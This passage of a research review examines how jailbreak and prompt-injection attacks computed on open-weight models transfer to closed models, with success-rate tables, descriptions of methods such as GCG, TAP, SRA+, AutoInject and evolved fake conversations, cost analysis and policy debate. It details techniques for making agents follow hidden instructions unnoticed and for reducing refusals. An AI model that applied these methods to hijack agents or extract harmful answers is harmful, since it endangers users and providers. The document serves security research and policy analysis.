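The cuts lowered the models' scores by at most about two percentage points on two tests of general usefulness. But the defence was tested against existing suffixes, which were computed without it in place. Many defences that stopped such suffixes later failed against adaptive attacks.

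The interventions by Ball and colleagues had smaller effects. They rephrased requests to change how strongly the requests triggered the refusal direction, but the correlation with success was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Adding the push to GCG's search on Llama 3.2 raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but giving the push too much weight lowered the rate below the original.

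None of these interventions tested transfer to another model. The best evidence on transfer comes from IRIS, the method by Huang and colleagues. Its suffixes avoid the refusal direction and transferred to GPT-4o far more often than ordinary GCG suffixes did. The refusal direction is therefore better supported as an explanation of transfer between models, and captured attention as an explanation of how a suffix works inside a single model.

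### Open models from the target's own developer

If similar models make better sources, the most useful open model for attacking a closed one may come from the same company. OpenAI has published the gpt-oss models, Google publishes Gemma, and Alibaba publishes many Qwen models while keeping some of its largest closed. These open models may share training data and methods with the company's closed ones. When Angell and colleagues trained one Llama model to imitate another, their similarity hardly changed, probably because the two already had much in common. An attacker with an open model from the same family as the target may therefore get much of the benefit of distillation without distilling anything.

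*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) computed GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B to make AI agents follow hidden instructions, then tested them on seven other models. The table shows success rates in per cent on Qwen3-4B, three models from the same family and the most vulnerable model from outside it.

| Model | Suffix computed for one task | Suffix computed for many tasks |
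|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |

The suffixes kept a good part of their effect on a Qwen model almost 60 times the size of the source model, but largely failed on other companies' models. This is what we would expect if similarity between models affects transfer. However, the larger Qwen models are also open-weight, so the suffixes' success on them doesn't show that they transfer to closed models.

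Transfer can be stronger still between versions of one model. *RouteHijack* (2026) reports that a suffix computed on one version of a Qwen3 model raised the success rate on its reasoning version from 0.6% to 27.8%. A suffix from the original Mixtral raised the rate from 23.9% to 41.7% on a version with extra preference training.

Evidence on closed targets is more limited. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) covers attacks that plant instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory. Prompts tuned on GPT-5-mini and used unchanged on GPT-5 worked between 0% and 70% of the time, depending on the type of memory. Both are closed OpenAI models, so the result shows that attacks can transfer between one company's models, but not that they would transfer from an open model to a closed one.

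The most direct test used image jailbreaks. In *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) matched each of four closed models with an open one and trained an attack generator on each open model. In three of the pairs, both models came from the same developer. They paired the fourth closed model, GPT-4o, with MiniGPT-4, which is unrelated to OpenAI despite its name.

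| Open source model | Closed target model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen-VL-Max | 51.2 |
| GLM-4V-9B | GLM-4V-Plus | 61.2 |
| Gemma 3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | GPT-4o | 55.2 |

Xiang and colleagues say their matched pairs did better than random ones, which supports the idea that related models make better sources. But the unrelated pair came second of the four, ahead of the Qwen and Google pairs. The targets also differ in how well they resist attacks, so a fair comparison would test several source models on the same target.

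These rates are surprisingly high given how completely image jailbreaks failed to transfer in 2024. Some of the success may come from what the picture visibly shows, because the underlying attack starts with a picture chosen to suit the harmful request and then alters it, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues relied on the computed pixels alone.

Attacks don't always transfer between models from the same developer either. Meade and colleagues' suffixes failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. Both sizes resisted suffixes well, so a model from the same developer may be a better source of attacks only when the target is fairly easy to jailbreak.

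At least one developer, Google, has checked for this risk. Shi and colleagues' tests at Google included attacks from Gemma 2 on Gemini, and Xiang and colleagues report that Google describes Gemma as coming from the same research and technology as Gemini. A company can also run a more informative test than any outsider. Before it releases an open model, it can compute attacks on that model and on an unrelated one of similar quality, then try both sets on its closed model to see how much the release would add to the risk. It could also measure how similar the models are.

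Companies that build private products on someone else's open model face a greater risk, because an attacker can download the original model. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes a way to compute attacks on the original model that are designed to transfer to fine-tuned versions. This might work because a short round of fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal coordinates unchanged, as the easy transfer of soft prompts among the 13 versions of Llama 3 suggests.

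## 2025 and 2026: text attacks from open models against current closed models

Adversarial suffixes computed on open models rarely work on closed models from 2025 and 2026. Readable text works much better, and open models still help attackers produce it. Research on text attacks lags behind model releases. The newest closed model tested in the studies below is Claude Opus 4.7, while image studies had tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 by August 2026.

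### Hidden instructions for AI agents

The most careful recent test of transfer concerns prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the study in which suffixes from Qwen3-4B kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models, used the AgentDojo benchmark. In AgentDojo, an AI agent uses tools to do everyday jobs such as summarising email, paying bills or booking travel. The attacker controls one piece of text that the agent will read along the way, such as the body of an email, and tries to make the agent do something the user never asked for. A program then checks the mailbox or bank account to see whether it happened, so no judge has to interpret a reply. This kind of attack is harder than a jailbreak because the agent has to use the right tool with the right details, not just agree.

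The researchers kept the attacker's instruction in plain words and used GCG to find 15 tokens to put before it and 15 to put after it that made the agent likely to announce that it would carry out the instruction. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, ran each search four times and tested each result six times. On Qwen3-4B itself, the attack succeeded 23.0% of the time when the search covered a single combination and 24.1% when it covered many.

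The transfer test used 20 combinations and included only searches that had produced at least one success on Qwen3-4B, which is why the success rates on the source model were much higher in this test, at 61.3% and 47.5%. This selection is reasonable for testing whether a working attack transfers, but it overstates the success an attacker would get by running a search and using whatever it produced. For example, the single-combination attacks kept about 40% of their success on Qwen3-32B. Applied to the 23.0% success rate before selection, that would be about 9%, assuming that attacks that fail on the source also fail on the target.

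On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even the selected attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash they succeeded up to 7.7% of the time. The computed tokens probably contributed to that higher rate, since *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) found that a bare instruction worked on the same model only 0.5% of the time, though on a wider selection of AgentDojo's tasks.

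The gradient was of little use here. On two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, the researchers compared GCG with an otherwise identical version that proposed token swaps at random. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and ordinary GCG about 25%. Both used Qwen3-4B to measure how much each swap helped, so an attacker would still want an open model, but more for its token probabilities than for its gradients.

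TAP, in which one model repeatedly rewrites an attack on another, outperformed GCG on every model the researchers tested with both. With GPT-5 writing the attacks, TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 4.5% on GPT-5. A version that searched for one wording to fit many tasks had a similar rate on GPT-5 (4.7%), but across four separate searches it succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations. GPT-5 can therefore be hijacked, but these attacks on it used only closed models.

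### From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* allows a direct comparison between two generations of OpenAI's models. In May 2026, it reported the following success rates, in per cent, on HarmBench requests.

| What the researchers tried | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| GCG suffixes, transferred | 31.3 | 0.0 |
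| PAIR | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| SRA, the researchers' own attack | 44.3 | 1.7 |
| SRA+, which searches on Vicuna | 46.7 | 18.7 |

GPT-4.1 answered 16.3% of the requests with no attack, and the transferred suffixes raised that by only 15 percentage points. It answered fewer requests with the handwritten jailbreaks than with no attack, perhaps because it had learned to recognise them.

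Every older attack failed on GPT-5. Success rates fell to zero even for PAIR and TAP, which don't rely on the target resembling an open model because they send attempts to the target itself and adjust them based on its replies. The drop was therefore not specific to transfer attacks.

The attack that still worked adds a short piece of fluent text to the request. SRA accepts any harmful answer with the right meaning, whereas GCG aims for one fixed opening, such as "Sure, here is". SRA extends the request only with tokens that are likely under the model used for the search, so a perplexity filter does not flag the added text. SRA+ uses Vicuna, an open model, as the source model for this search.

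Fluency alone doesn't explain the 18.7%. SRA+ succeeded on 1.7% of requests to GPT-5 when it added one token at a time, and on 16.7%, 18.7% and 16.0% when it added pieces of up to two, four and eight tokens. The researchers think longer pieces hold their meaning together better. The search could also take up to 2,500 steps per request and was designed to stop once a candidate drew a harmful answer. A comparison with a single GCG suffix would be fair only if GPT-5 saw one candidate per request.

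It's unclear how much of this resistance comes from GPT-5 itself, because the researchers used it through Microsoft's Azure service, which adds its own filters. They say GPT-5 often started to write a harmful answer before a filter intercepted it. But according to the error message they quote, the problem was the prompt. If Azure rejected the prompt, GPT-5 may never have processed it.

The success rates count both refusals and filter blocks as failures. The distinction hardly matters to a company that wants to keep harmful answers away from users, but it is important for judging whether open and closed models share flaws, because a block by an outer filter doesn't show whether the model itself would have resisted the attack.

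### New papers, old targets

Other papers from 2026 report much higher transfer rates, but on older models. *TAO-Attack*, from March, changes the search objective. Ordinary GCG can produce a suffix that makes the model open agreeably and then refuse. TAO-Attack first penalises refusals that follow the agreeable opening. Once the opening appears, it penalises the harmless continuation the model has just produced, which pushes the search towards a different one.

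The researchers used 25 requests to compute one suffix on Vicuna, then tested it on a larger set that included those 25. The table compares its success rates (%) with those of an ordinary GCG suffix.

| Target | GCG | TAO-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30 | 82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0 | 4 |

*SALSA* trains a small network on 1,686 existing GCG suffixes and samples new ones from it, which takes about 0.04 seconds for a hundred. It reports success rates of 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o, counting a request as a success if any of a hundred suffixes works. If every suffix had the same independent chance of working on every request, a chance of 0.6% would be enough to reach 45%. The chance surely varies between requests, so the true average is higher, but a single suffix is still likely to be weak. On Llama 2 13B, where the researchers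 varied the number of samples, the success rate was 96% with a hundred suffixes and 5% with one.

SALSA is better than its predecessor, AmpleGCG-Plus, at producing suffixes that transfer to GPT-4o, so repeated tries don't fully explain its success. AmpleGCG-Plus also had a hundred tries per request, but it succeeded on just 1% of requests, or 22% with suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco added to its training data. GPT-4o was the newest closed model SALSA was tried on, so it is unknown whether any of its suffixes transfer to GPT-5.

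GPT-3.5 is a poor measure of progress, although testing on it makes results easy to compare with those of earlier papers. TAO-Attack gained 52 points over GCG on GPT-3.5, but between 2 and 8 points on the three other models. A paper can therefore accurately report a large improvement in transfer to closed models even if its attack is nearly useless against companies' current main models.

### What an attack costs

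Computed suffixes are also expensive. Ehghaghi and colleagues put different attacks on a common scale by counting the arithmetic operations each one needs. With their settings, the search part of one GCG step costs about

(128 + 3) × 2 × N × L

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *L* the number of tokens it reads. The 128 is for testing candidate suffixes and the 3 is an allowance for the gradient. With 100 tokens, a step costs about 13 trillion operations on a model with half a billion parameters and 210 trillion on one with 8 billion.

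Transfer can save compute because the attacker can search on a small model and then attack a large one. The transfer test reached 15% success, but its target was the open model Qwen3-8B rather than a closed product. Per operation, the transferred attack yielded about four times as much success as a direct GCG attack on a Qwen2.5 model of similar size, though this compares two different targets.

The paper's results list the source model as the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but its description of the set-up lists Tulu3-8B-DPO, which is as large as the target. If the source was Tulu3-8B-DPO, searching on it instead of the target would have saved the attacker very little computation.

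Readable attacks needed even less compute. On Qwen3-4B, ready-made templates passed a 50% success rate after about 21 trillion operations and PAIR after about 31 trillion. GCG had not reached 50% when the test ended after ten steps, but a normal GCG search runs for hundreds of steps, so this result is better evidence of how much compute GCG needs than of how often it can succeed.

### Conversations evolved on an open model

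Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, searched for whole conversations instead of suffixes. The attacker invents an exchange between a user and an assistant that makes the harmful request look like a natural next step, then sends the whole conversation in a single query.

The attacker, the open model Qwen3-8B, writes a conversation. The software sends it to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a judge scores the reply from 0 to 5. Qwen3-8B then gets some of the earlier conversations as examples, with a preference for those that scored well, along with the judge's reasons, and writes another. It makes up to 100 attempts per request. The search uses no gradients, so gpt-oss-120B is a source model only in the sense that the attacker can practise on it without usage limits or outside monitoring.

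A score of 4 means the reply gives nearly complete instructions. When the researchers simply asked gpt-oss-120B, none of its replies to the 50 test requests reached that score. The search produced a reply that did for 40% of the requests within ten attempts and for 90% within a hundred.

The conversation's format contributed a good deal to the attacks' success. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues presented the attacks they had found to four open models in three ways. The success rate averaged 37.5% with the final message alone, 73.5% with the whole exchange pasted into one user message, and 97.5% with the turns properly separated.

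They then replayed their 40 most harmful conversations, unchanged, on closed models:

| Closed target | Successes out of 40 | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 15.0 |

These attacks transferred from an open model to closed ones, and their success rates on GPT-5 and Gemini are far above any that computed suffixes have achieved on comparable models. The rates don't measure the share of all requests that an attacker could get answered, because the 40 conversations were the best the search had found. The judge was gpt-oss-120B, the same model the attacks were developed on, and no humans checked its scores. A search that runs for a hundred attempts against one judge may find attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

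The same conversations worked equally often on GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the attacks can't have transferred to GPT-5 mainly because it and gpt-oss-120B both come from OpenAI. Of the 40 conversations, 21 or 22 fewer worked on the Claude models than on GPT-5. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but it could come from Anthropic's training, from filters around the model, or from both.

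GPT-5 is not resistant to text attacks in general, even though PAIR and TAP failed on every request in the HarmBench comparison. Those two attacks rewrite a single message, while the other study used prepared conversations, 28 of 40 of which (70%) succeeded. The two studies used different requests, judges and routes to the model, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

### Open models trained to write injections

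In *Learning to Inject*, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a very small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write prompt injections for AgentDojo. Their method, AutoInject, queries the target directly, up to 260 times for each combination of task and goal, so it doesn't rely on attacks transferring from an open model.

The difficulty is that almost every early attempt fails. The training method generates a group of attempts and compares each one's reward, *R*ᵢ, with the rest of the group:

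advantage = (Rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

If every attempt fails and scores zero, there are no differences to learn from. AutoInject therefore has another model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each attempt with the best one so far, and adds its verdict to the reward:

R = α · (injection succeeded) + β · (user's task succeeded) + γ · P(better than the best so far)

The last term is a probability between 0 and 1, so two failed attacks can get different rewards, and the attacker model can improve before any attack has succeeded. The middle term favours injections that also let the agent finish the user's job, which makes the hijacking less noticeable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker usually couldn't observe whether the agent finished the job, and the term is optional.

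The table gives success rates in per cent for the best of six handwritten templates and for AutoInject.

| Closed target | Best template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6 | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7 | 12.6 |

The Claude figures cover only AgentDojo's banking tasks. The researchers reached the model through a service that adds an Amazon filter, which they think probably lowered the success rate. The other three models are small and cheap, so none of these rates shows how well AutoInject would work against a company's best model.

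Part of AutoInject's lead comes from having up to 260 tries per combination. A comparison run used Qwen2.5-1.5B without any training or feedback and kept its best attempt. On the banking tasks, this untrained attacker did nearly as well as the full method against GPT-4.1-nano, succeeding 90.5% of the time compared with 97.7%. Against GPT-5-nano, a harder target, training and feedback together roughly doubled the success rate, from 17.4% to 36.6%.

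Open weights help here because the attacker can retrain the model that writes the attacks, but they are not essential. In the earlier AgentDojo study, TAP with GPT-5 as the writer did slightly better on Qwen3-4B (44.6%) than AutoInject did (42.5%). But closed models sometimes refuse to write attacks. When GPT-5-mini was the writer, 37% of the searches ended with an outright refusal and no injection, and some of the injections it did write warned the agent that they were malicious. Changing the instructions to present the work as a security assessment reduced these outright refusals to 2%, but politely formatted refusals rose from 10% to 21%. An attacker with an open model can train it to stop refusing and adding warnings, and no provider sees the requests.

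AutoInject computed the attacks for its own transfer tests on GPT-5-nano, a closed model, so the tests don't measure transfer from open-weight models. They do show that transfer can be erratic. With one fixed goal across 16 banking tasks, the attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On eight combinations from all parts of the benchmark, they succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini.

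### Why computed suffixes stopped working

Some of the decline may be due to the attacks themselves. TAO-Attack computed its suffix on Vicuna, a model from 2023, and the AgentDojo study used a single source model with 4 billion parameters. According to that study, a search over several source models might transfer better, as the jump from 1% to 22% for AmpleGCG-Plus also suggests. None of these papers reports a long search over several recent open models followed by a test on GPT-5 or a recent Claude. The low rates are therefore good evidence that the suffixes researchers have tried transfer poorly, but weaker evidence that no one could compute better ones.

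Transfer may also have declined because closed models now resemble the available open ones less. The AgentDojo results fit this explanation, since the suffixes still worked on much larger Qwen models, so size alone doesn't stop them. But GPT-5 also resisted attacks that don't depend on resemblance. TAP can adapt to each target, yet its success rate fell about tenfold between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5. GCG's fell more than thirtyfold, from 61.3% to under 2%. GCG's larger drop could come from dissimilarity, or GPT-5 could be better at ignoring gibberish, and the two comparisons cover different selections of tasks. Dissimilarity may well add to the decline, but it can't explain the zeros that PAIR and TAP scored on GPT-5.

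Reasoning seems to protect models only modestly. The best comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before it acts. Attacks computed on a single combination had a success rate about 3 points lower on the reasoning version, and those computed on many had a rate about 7 points lower. SRA+ succeeded on nearly every request to open reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. OpenAI may train its models to reason about safety in a way that others don't, but none of these studies compared GPT-5 with and without reasoning.

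An injection that needs an agent to act at once also fails if the agent asks a question first, whether or not it has noticed anything wrong. GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking for more details, even when the injection told it not to ask questions. Chen and colleagues saw Claude Haiku 4.5 do the same so consistently that it couldn't be tested properly with AgentDojo. Such questions can't explain the decline in jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user and can answer them.

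Better safety training is the obvious explanation for the rest, but it doesn't protect equally against every kind of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning. With the extra training, PAIR's success rate within ten steps fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. They think this is because the extra training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes. If training made GPT-5 resistant to suffixes, OpenAI probably included suffixes or something similar in it, as Souly and colleagues suspected of earlier models.

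A filter outside the model would produce much the same results as refusals by the model itself. GPT-5 refused every plain HarmBench request, while GPT-4.1 answered 16.3% of them, but GPT-5's refusals could come from the model or from Azure's filter. If both models had the same filter with the same settings, the filter alone couldn't explain the difference, but the published rates don't show whether they did. Azure returns a distinctive error when it blocks something, so researchers could tell the two cases apart by counting those errors.

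## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over whether open models helped defenders or attackers more

In the week after the suffixes came out, the Center for AI Safety blamed Meta for publishing models that endanger other companies' products, and Bruce Schneier defended research on open models. Neither asked what would have happened without open weights. Attackers might have broken ChatGPT anyway, and the companies might have found the same flaws in private. AI policy writers soon began comparing outcomes with and without open weights, though rarely for transfer attacks.

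### What the policy papers say about transfer

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that developers should not publish some future models, at least at first. They gave three ways published weights help people misuse a model: anyone can delete its safety filter, anyone can fine-tune it for harmful work, and jailbreaks become easier to compute, including ones that work on unmodified copies. For the third, they relied on Zou and colleagues' paper, which they took as evidence that publishing one model can expose vulnerabilities in others.

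They overstated the attack's strength, writing that the suffixes "reliably" make a model obey and that the method works on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 complied with fewer than half of the requests, even when success with any of four suffixes counted, and Claude 2 complied with about 2%.

Seger and colleagues base the rest of their case on a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe for judging whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Its criteria are whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, how many people will help to find fixes, how good the fixes are and how easily they spread. In ordinary software, publishing bugs usually helps defenders more, because attackers would find many of them anyway and automatic updates remove them. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publication in AI tends to help attackers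 more, because flaws in a model are hard to trace, fixes are partial, and people who have downloaded a model may never install them.

The point about partial fixes has held up well, since many published defences later failed. The point about installing fixes doesn't apply to transfer attacks, because when a suffix computed on Vicuna works on ChatGPT, only OpenAI has to install a fix.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. Under their framework, an analyst should name the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, show evidence of extra risk, consider how easily new defences could deal with it, and state the assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier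 studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. In their own analysis of two cases, open models added little risk when used to search for software vulnerabilities, but considerable risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent.

Transfer attacks are not among the seven kinds of misuse that Kapoor and colleagues consider, but they list Zou and colleagues' paper in an appendix as an example of research that open models made possible. Within about four months, one group had used the same result to warn about open weights and another had used it to show their benefits.

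In July 2024 NTIA (2024), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, cites the 2023 work under both the benefits and the risks of open weights. An endnote on the benefits lists Zou and colleagues' paper as safety research. In discussing the risks, NTIA accepts that experiments on open weights often help researchers defend against new attacks, but warns that attackers can also learn from them how to attack closed models, because open models "are easier to manipulate and can share properties with closed models". The endnote to that warning cites Seger and colleagues for a jailbreak, found on Llama 2, that works on GPT-4 and Claude. Zou and colleagues had in fact used Vicuna and Guanaco, not Llama 2, to compute the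 suffixes that transferred.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says in its chapter on open-weight models that malicious actors may be able to use open models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. It says these flaws are harder to find using the closed models alone, because their providers have more control and monitor use. It lists as a benefit that more people can test an open model and find its flaws, but doesn't mention there that a researcher could also use an open model to warn the owner of a closed one, as Zou and colleagues did.

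None of these passages gives a success rate for transfer. This matters more for Seger and colleagues, whose argument depends on the attack working, than for the 2026 report, whose warning is qualified with "may".

### What an attacker could do with queries alone

People were already writing and sharing working jailbreaks by hand before GCG was published, and by the end of 2023 two automated methods, PAIR and TAP, could produce them without the target's weights. TAP, released in December, explores several rewrites of a request at once and drops the unpromising ones. In its original tests on 50 AdvBench requests, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 on 90%, using about 29 queries per request, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with about 40. Zou and colleagues had reached 46.9% on GPT-4 with GCG, counting a request as a success if any of four transferred strings worked. They used different requests and a different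 judge, so the gap is only approximate, but within five months of GCG's publication an attacker could do at least as well by querying the target directly.

Attackers could also use random search as long as companies returned token probabilities. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reported that it succeeded on all 50 of their requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They also reported 100% success on Claude, using other methods because its interface did not return token probabilities.

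These attacks depended partly on open weights. PAIR and TAP need a model to write the attempts, and their inventors used Vicuna. A closed model can do the writing, as GPT-5 did in the AgentDojo study, but it may refuse, as GPT-5-mini often did. A person can also write the attempts, but that takes more time.

Some companies also sell fine-tuning, in which they train a private copy of their model on examples a customer uploads. In October 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, raising the share of harmful requests it answered from about 2% to 89%. The following month, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues reported a 95% success rate on GPT-4 after training on 340 examples. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found the same weakness in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and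 Gemini 1.5 Pro.

For comparison, NTIA cites a study that removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200. Money was evidently not the obstacle in either case, but the owner of a closed model has more ways to respond. Seger and colleagues point out that a company can inspect the examples a customer uploads, close the account or withdraw the service. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, cite Qi's work as a reason not to assume that a closed model is safe.

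Open weights still gave attackers two advantages, one of which was privacy. The search in *ContextualJailbreak* could run to 5,000 conversations on an open model, where no company could see them, and the researchers then sent only 40 to each closed model. Running the whole search on GPT-5 would have given OpenAI many chances to notice. But privacy matters less when an attack takes only 29 queries, which would hardly stand out among a busy user's messages.

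An attacker who alters images needs a gradient through some vision encoder to do it efficiently, and the open-weight model CLIP supplies one. Without CLIP, a dishonest merchant could use cruder tricks, such as a visible "Best Deal" label, but that label fooled GPT-4o less than half as often as altered pixels did. The merchant could also adjust an image by querying the target model thousands of times, but the model's owner could detect that. The argument that open weights give attackers something they would otherwise lack is therefore much stronger for images than for text, although the policy papers' examples of transfer are all about text.

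The answer also depends on which weights the comparison assumes are unavailable. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it goes beyond what closed models, other technology and already published weights make possible. By that test, a new release adds almost no risk of the image attacks, since CLIP is already public. A new open model would add to the risk only if it were a better source of transferable attacks than existing open models, for example because it closely resembles its developer's closed model.

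A weakness of this test is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. A library of source models could grow this way, with each release seeming to add little risk. For image attacks, the total risk seems to level off, at least with present methods, since a fourth source encoder barely improved O-Attack.

Few people have measured whether open models helped defenders or attackers more. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. Kapoor and colleagues made the same criticism nearly three years earlier.

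### What people who misuse chatbots have been caught doing

If transfer attacks mattered much to criminals, some should have turned up by now. Xinyue Shen and colleagues assembled the largest early collection of real jailbreaks for *"Do Anything Now"*. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The typical jailbreak is in plain language and assigns the model a character without rules or claims that the user has special privileges. The five most effective worked on about 95% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

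The collection can't show whether open models helped defenders or attackers more. More than half of the period it covers had passed before anyone published GCG, and people who post jailbreaks on Reddit may not resemble people who use them for crime. The collection does provide the baseline that Kapoor and colleagues ask for. Anyone who wanted to jailbreak GPT-4 in 2023 could copy a working prompt from a website, which took less skill than using Vicuna to search for one.

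In January 2025, Google's threat analysts reviewed how state-backed groups had used Gemini and reported no original or persistent attempts at prompt attacks. The groups had tried basic measures, such as rephrasing a request or pasting in a public jailbreak, and had failed. In November 2025, Google described a group linked to China that got help from Gemini by claiming to be taking part in a hacking contest.

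The cases Anthropic reported were more serious, but the methods were no more technical. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in a campaign to extort at least 17 organisations. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same agent to attack about 30 targets and had succeeded in a few cases. The group told Claude that it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and split the work into tasks that looked harmless.

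Other people misused closed models without relying on an ingenious prompt. In early 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a group that used stolen customer credentials to reach its Azure OpenAI service and sold access to others. OpenAI's reports that year mostly describe people using ChatGPT to speed up familiar kinds of fraud, propaganda and hacking.

Attackers also use open models directly. According to Google, malware that the Russian military group APT28 used against Ukraine sent requests to an open Qwen model, which wrote commands for collecting files. An earlier example is less certain because the main text of NTIA's report says that Llama 2 "may have helped" criminals steal employees' login details, while an endnote says that it has helped. NTIA also inferred from OpenAI's account of state-backed hackers using ChatGPT that adversaries may choose closed models even when open ones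 are available.

In these 2025 cases, the companies describe attackers using stories, false identities, public jailbreaks and stolen accounts, but do not mention suffixes computed on open models. If criminals were using the original GCG suffixes in large numbers, someone would probably have reported it, because gibberish at the end of a request is easy to spot in a log and Google's analysts had specifically looked for prompt attacks.

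The companies' reports are much weaker evidence about newer attacks. A fluent jailbreak developed on gpt-oss-120B reads like one written by a person, so an analyst who sees it in a log can't tell where it came from. An altered photo also looks like an ordinary one. Companies report only the cases they catch and choose to publish. Most importantly, nobody keeps central logs of models that people run on their own machines, so nobody can tell from these reports whether open or closed models lead to more harm.

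### Which defensive findings needed weights

The same test applies to defenders. The table takes findings described earlier and considers who else could have made them.

| Finding | What the researchers used | Who could have found it without public weights |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient search gets past refusals (Zou and colleagues) | Gradients of Vicuna and Llama 2 | Any developer, on its own model |
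| Suffixes work across companies (Zou and colleagues) | Weights of some models, queries to others | A developer willing to attack its competitors' products |
| Attacks transfer better between similar models (Angell and colleagues) | Internal numbers from 20 models by three developers | Outsiders with access to several companies' models |
| Suffixes suppress the refusal direction (Ball and colleagues) | Internal activations of four models | Any developer, on its own model |
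| Phrase matching exaggerates success (Souly and colleagues) | Replies from open and closed models, human ratings | Almost anyone, since this mostly needs queries |
| Twelve defences fail (Nasr and colleagues) | Copies of the defences, mainly queried | The designers of each defence, or testers they invited |

Closed developers could therefore have made most of these findings, but they might not have published them. A company that discovers a general way to break its own product has good reasons to keep quiet, and OpenAI would not tell Fast Company whether it had known about the suffixes. Outsiders cannot tell whether any developer found gradient attacks before July 2023 and said nothing.

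Seger and colleagues propose a middle course, in which a developer gives the weights to vetted researchers or offers a special interface that lets them fine-tune and examine a model without downloading it. Vetted access could have been enough to produce the 2023 GCG paper, since Meta first released LLaMA only to researchers who applied, and a team from Carnegie Mellon would very likely have qualified. But someone leaked LLaMA's weights within about a week, and Seger and colleagues warn that such leaks are likely to be frequent. An interface is harder to leak than a file, but it also lets the developer influence which experiments people can run.

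They also warn that developers would choose friendly auditors. Research like the study by Meade and colleagues could then be lost. That study mainly found that a well-known result was weaker than people thought, and it required 13 models from several developers. An independent team asking each developer for access might have been refused by some, or spent a year negotiating.

Public bounties don't require access to a model's weights, since anyone can find and report a jailbreak through the ordinary interface. OpenAI ran one for ChatGPT, offering $20,000 of credit in prizes. It received over 1,500 submissions but said they contained few problems that its own testers hadn't found. This is some evidence that having many outside testers helps less than people hope, at least when they can only send messages.

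Open weights also stay the same, an advantage that is hard to replace. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers regularly retire closed models, and that this has undermined reproducible research. Kolter, for example, could only guess why suffixes stopped working on ChatGPT for a while in 2023. Anyone can still rerun the attack on the Llama 2 that Zou and colleagues used and get a comparable result. A closed-model developer could promise to keep old versions available to researchers, but few outsiders could hold it to that promise.

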